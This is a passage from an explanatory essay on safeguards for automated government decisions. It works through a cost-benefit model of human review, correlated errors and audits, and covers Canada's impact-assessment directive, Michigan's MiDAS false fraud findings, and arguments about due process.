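The review costs 6 per claim and prevents one error in every hundred claims, so it is worth its cost when an error does more than 600 of harm. If an error does less harm than that, as with a wrong parking refund, the office might reasonably let the software decide alone. If an error does more than 4,900 of harm, the office should keep its staff unless it can find a better design.

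All these numbers are invented, and harm is the hardest to estimate. Suppose nine out of ten wrongly refused tenants recover their money after an appeal that costs them 500 in time and borrowing, while the tenth loses her home, which costs her 30,000. The average is 3,450, which is over the software's limit of 2,750 even though nine of the ten lost only 500. An office that surveyed a handful of tenants could easily miss the eviction and underestimate the harm.

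The formula also doesn't distinguish wrong refusals from wrong grants. Suppose a wrong refusal does 5,000 of harm and a wrong grant costs the public 400. Staff who make three errors of each kind per hundred claims do 16,200 of harm. Software that makes one wrong refusal and seven wrong grants per hundred does 7,800, even though it makes more errors overall. An office therefore needs to know what kinds of errors its system makes as well as how many.

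### When one fault affects every case

We have assumed so far that the software gets 8% of claims wrong every year. Real systems also break, for example when somebody changes a data feed or miscodes a new rule. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a fault that raises that year's error rate to 40%. The expected error rate is then 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 40% = 9.6%. The software now makes on average 3.6 more errors per hundred claims than staff, and the limit drops from 2,750 to about 1,530.

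Even this average understates the harm the software does. An office with 100,000 claims a year would make 8,000 mistakes in a normal year and 40,000 in a bad one. If the tribunal can hear 10,000 cases a year, most victims of the bad year will wait far longer than usual and suffer more as a result. If the harm per error doubles in that year, the limit falls again, to about 980.

Statisticians call such mistakes correlated errors, meaning that when one case goes wrong, others are likely to go wrong too. Staff can also make correlated errors, since a badly written circular goes to all of them. But 200 officials will not all misread it in the same way, and one of them may call head office to ask what it means.

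Five years without a fault are weak evidence that a system is safe, because even with a 5% yearly risk, an office has a 77% chance of seeing no fault in that time. The review of refusals may also help less than expected. If it removes one error in eight in a bad year, as it does in a normal one, the limit for the reviewed system is about 2,040, not 4,900. The office would gain more by noticing the fault quickly.

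### What each safeguard changes

Some safeguards prevent errors, others reduce the harm an error does or shorten the life of a fault.

| Safeguard | Effect on the sum | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval, human refusal | Fewer wrong refusals, more staff time | Nobody notices wrong grants |
| Rules that tighten with the stakes | Spends review where errors hurt most | The office underrates the stakes |
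| Public register of systems | Helps outsiders find a fault sooner | Offices leave systems out |
| Audit of random cases | Shortens a fault | Nobody acts on the result |
| Named responsible official | Gives somebody a reason to stop a bad system | The official has no power to stop it |
| Easy appeal | Less harm per error | People never learn of the decision |
| Tested way back to manual work | Shortens a fault | The experienced staff have left |

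Splitting claims by difficulty can lower both cost and errors. Suppose half of the claims are simple, and staff get 3% of those and 9% of the hard ones wrong, while the software gets 2% and 14% wrong. These rates match the earlier averages of 6% for staff and 8% for the software. If the software takes the simple claims and staff take the hard ones, the error rate falls to 5.5% and the processing cost to 32.5, assuming that a hard claim still costs 60 when staff process it. Both figures are lower than in the all-staff office, so the office would not have to accept more errors to save money.

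The difficulty is sorting the claims correctly, because software with no field for back pay would treat the cleaner's claim as simple. If one hard claim in ten goes to the software by mistake, and the software gets all of those wrong, total errors rise to about 10%. Many offices would therefore do better to sort by outcome, letting software approve clear cases and sending every possible refusal to a person. Canada's immigration department has used a version of this for visitor visas, in which software can find a routine applicant eligible but only an officer can refuse one.

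Errors in automatic approvals can also go unnoticed, because people rarely appeal against a decision in their favour. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* describes how the US veterans' department automated its disability ratings and significantly overestimated what veterans should have received. Staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million automated assessments. The veterans may have needed the money, but the department had not decided to raise their benefits.

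Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new federal systems since 2020, is the best-known attempt to match safeguards to the stakes of a decision. Before a department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision, it must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers determine which of four levels the system falls under, based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The requirements for explaining decisions and having experts review the system also become stricter as the level rises, and the department must publish its assessment.

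The directive requires departments to spend money on review where harm per error, as defined in the formula, is high. It also covers systems that only assist officials, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official sign the decision. Its weakness is that departments answer the questionnaire about their own projects, and a manager in a hurry has a reason to rate the effects as modest. Outsiders can use the published assessments to challenge the level a department has chosen. But the assessments record what a department promised before launch, so they are poor evidence of whether errors later fell.

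Registers have a similar problem. The UK requires central departments to publish records of significant algorithmic tools, yet Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Even a complete entry may not reveal a fault. The Dutch register described the three employees who would handle each Smart Check case in Amsterdam, but the city found the bias through its own testing. Schmitz and colleagues found that well-established oversight in the German agencies they studied generally existed only where the law required it, which suggests that voluntary registers and codes will do little on their own.

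An audit of random cases is cheap by comparison. If the office handles about 8,300 claims a month, it can have a specialist redo 100 of them from the original documents. In a normal month she will find about 8 errors, and during the fault about 40. Such a jump is very unlikely to be chance, so the office would know about the fault within a month. If it then stopped the system at once, the expected error rate would fall from 9.6% to about 8.1%. Even with the audit's cost of about 0.7 per claim included, the limit would return to roughly 2,550. Small audits are bad at catching slow decline, however. To detect a rise from 8% to 10% reliably, the office would need a sample of about 1,500.

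Somebody also has to act on the audit. A named official can do this only if she has the authority to switch the system off; otherwise she is just someone to blame. She also needs something ready to replace the system. Amsterdam could end its pilot because its caseworkers were still there, but Arkansas found it much harder to return to its nurses' judgement.

An office can keep the manual route open by having staff decide a random tenth of all claims from beginning to end. In the example, this adds 5.5 to the average claim. It keeps staff in practice and gives the office a live comparison between people and software, which Amsterdam lacked during its pilot. The office would still have too few people to take over the whole workload in a crisis, so it would also need a rule for which claims come first.

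An easy appeal mainly reduces harm. If a tenant can correct a mistake by telephone in a week, she may never fall behind with her rent. A sudden rise in successful appeals also shows, at no extra cost, that something has gone wrong. Both benefits depend on people knowing about the decision, and in Michigan many did not.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, when the state needed money. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor had found it might be missing millions of dollars in overpayments.

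MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe and cost $44.4 million. According to Charette, the agency wanted to pay only people who were entitled to benefits, respond to claims faster and eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. The old system required a person to review accusations of fraud. MiDAS could make a finding of fraud and start collecting the money without human review, so on the ladder it both made decisions and carried them out.

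The number of people suspected of fraud soon rose fivefold, and the agency called the system a success. Much of the increase came from false accusations. People quote several error rates, often as if they measured the same thing.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 93% wrong | An early state review of some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged |
| 85% wrong | A later review of 40,195 findings that software made alone |
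| 44% wrong | The same review's 22,589 findings with some human involvement |
| 92% not upheld | Fraud findings that reached a judge |

The 93% figure comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the next two from Charette. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reported the judges' results. It noted that the 92% includes cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so not all of those people won outright. The 85% is the most useful figure because it covers every finding the software made alone. It is a share of accusations, not of all claims, so it can't be compared with the 8% in the housing example.

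False findings were far less common when staff were involved, but a rate of 44% is still very bad. The comparison may overstate the benefit of human involvement if staff handled cases that were easier to judge. Suppose, though, that human review accounted for the whole drop of 41 percentage points, and that each review took two hours at $60 an hour. Review would then have been worth its $120 cost if a false accusation did more than about $290 of harm.

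The harm was usually much greater. The agency could demand the disputed benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a wrongly alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Carr describes people who lost homes and cars, went bankrupt and still fail credit checks.

The right to appeal did not reliably protect people. Michigan Public (2016) reported that people had only 30 days to contest a finding and that, according to the state auditor, many had never received notice. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that the agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014 and took his tax refund the following June, even though he had protested on time. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money.

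The appeals system also became overloaded, as one would expect with correlated errors. FOX 17 reported that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. One source of the shared error was technical. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records point to a major fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

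A monthly audit would have caught this almost immediately. In a random sample of 100 automated findings, about 85 would have been wrong. If an investigator had spent ten hours on each at $60 an hour, the audit would have cost $60,000. The agency instead kept issuing purely automated findings until September 2015, when it stopped under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. The state auditor's two reports on the agency received an award for impact, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and Claimant Services* (2018), but they came out in February and April 2016, too late to prevent the harm.

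Suppose, generously, that the agency cut all 400 jobs on the first day and saved $75,000 a year on each, or $60 million over two years. About 34,200 automated findings were false, so the saving disappears if the average false accusation did more than about $1,760 of harm. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for some 3,000 people, or nearly $6,700 each before any legal fees, on top of earlier refunds. The losses would match the whole saving if the other 31,200 false accusations did an average of about $1,280 of harm each. Given the penalties and seizures, they quite likely did at least that much, but nobody has measured it.

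The calculation leaves out the $44.4 million that MiDAS cost to build, because the state used the software for many more years. It also leaves out the $78 million contract for a replacement, which Bridge Michigan reported. All software eventually needs replacing, so only part of that cost is due to the failure. The agency has since switched to the new system, according to Metro Times.

However, income from fraud findings and fines helped raise the agency's own funds from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Taking money from an innocent person saves the public as a whole nothing, since it only transfers it to the agency. But every uncorrected error brought the agency income, and an organisation in that position has little reason to look for its mistakes, even when an audit is cheap.

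### The case that the trade-off is real

Safeguards use staff and money that could otherwise go towards deciding the claims of people still waiting. Suppose the housing office has a budget of 6 million and 300,000 claims. If each claim costs 60 for staff to decide, they can decide 100,000. The other 200,000 tenants get nothing, however carefully the office treats the first group. Software with human review could decide every claim for 3.3 million. In a related point, Powell wrote that the cost of protecting people who are probably ineligible may come out of "the pockets of the deserving".

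Discretion and accountability are also often inversely related, according to Goldsmith and Yang. If officials tailor each decision to the individual, auditors have no common standard to check it against. But officials held to a strict standard may become slower, less helpful and less willing to carry out the policy. Goldsmith and Yang do not think discretion and accountability are incompatible, since officials must justify their actions either way.

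Safeguards can also stop useful projects. The German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed often described relations between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, with repeated rounds of changes before approval. Some teams scaled back their plans before seeking approval. Nobody counts the benefits of a tool that never reaches the public, so this loss is easy to overlook.

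These are good arguments against assuming that safeguards have no drawbacks. They are weaker arguments for dropping safeguards to help people in the queue, because the money saved may never reach them. According to Charette, Michigan used the surplus from its fraud findings to cover state spending. An office that wants to cut reviews to help waiting claimants should commit the savings to deciding their claims.

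### The case that accountability pays for itself

On this view, checks are part of running an office well because they catch mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. Michigan's scheme and Robodebt, which left the Australian government with a large net loss, are both examples. In each case, people outside the agency found the error long before it stopped, and the agency would have saved money by listening to them.

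Some systems can strengthen oversight while saving work. Goldsmith and Yang describe SALER, which the regional government of Valencia in Spain uses to look for financial irregularities in public purchasing. It raises alerts, and civil servants decide how to respond. An auditor who could read only a few contracts a week can start with the ones that look odd. Schmitz and colleagues also heard that projects went better when compliance experts joined the team from the beginning, although this evidence comes from a few people describing their own work.

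The claim is too strong if it covers every safeguard. In the housing example, reviewing refusals cut errors from 8% to 7% at a cost of 6 per claim. A second reviewer who also cost 6 per claim but cut errors only from 7% to 6.9% would be worth the cost only if an error did more than 6,000 of harm. The famous scandals are also a biased sample, because they are the cases in which a check would have been worth the most, while audits that find nothing are rarely reported.

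Checks may also benefit society but not the agency. Most of the harm in Michigan fell on people who could not make the agency compensate them. The Michigan Supreme Court changed that in 2022, when it held by four votes to three that people could seek money damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. Agencies that face such claims have to count harm they could previously ignore. But the threat is distant. Bauserman's case began in 2015 and was settled more than eight years later, and the managers who chose the system may well have moved on by then.

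### The case that some rights have no price

The strictest view is that a person has a right to know the case against her and to answer it, whether or not the benefits outweigh the expense. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 welfare case, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a lower court's statement that the expense "does not justify denying a hearing" that meets ordinary standards of due process, and upheld that court's decision. The Michigan majority reasoned similarly about remedies. It rejected an older test that weighed several factors and held that courts must provide a remedy for every constitutional violation, not only where they think it wise. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such claims for damages, while the third would have kept the older test and refused damages under it.

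There are also practical reasons to distrust a total of harm. If an office measures harm by lost earnings, a day at a tribunal costs a cleaner on 80 a day much less than a consultant on 800. The office would protect the consultant more carefully, although the cleaner is more likely to miss a rent payment. Adding up harm also hides who bears it. A system that halves errors overall but makes nearly all the remaining ones against migrants would look like an improvement.

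A hearing may matter even when it doesn't change the result, because a person who has explained herself and received an answer can accept a refusal more easily. Experiments on public acceptance give this idea some support, including the British work in which Wuttke and his co-authors found a loss of perceived control. In a 2021 study by the Dutch researcher Rosanna Nagtegaal, public employees were comfortable with algorithms making simple decisions, such as reimbursing travel costs, but thought it fairer for people to make complex ones, such as judging someone's performance at work.

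Nagtegaal's result is about how complex a decision is, not how much is at stake. A benefit claim can be simple to calculate and still decide whether a family keeps its home. Both experiments also asked people to react to descriptions, and their views may change once they receive a refusal themselves. Public approval also cannot settle whether a procedure is fair, because most people never need housing benefit and a majority might accept a process that fails the few who do.

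The difficulty for the strict view is that every procedure takes resources, so somebody has to decide how much procedure a right includes. Even *Goldberg* allowed welfare recipients to bring a lawyer without requiring the state to pay for one. *Mathews* then limited the hearing to cases where the court thought it would do enough good. A government that promised everyone a full trial over a small overpayment would soon have to break that promise or stop paying benefits.

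A workable compromise is to set a minimum that cannot be given up for any saving, and use the sum only for choices above it. For the housing office, the minimum might be a notice that reaches the tenant, the actual reason for a refusal, and a person who can review the claim before she loses money. If one tenant in twenty asks for a review and each review takes 20 of staff time, the average cost of a claim handled by software would rise from 5 to 6, compared with 60 for staff. The office would keep almost all of its saving, and the cleaner could explain her back pay to someone with the power to disregard it.
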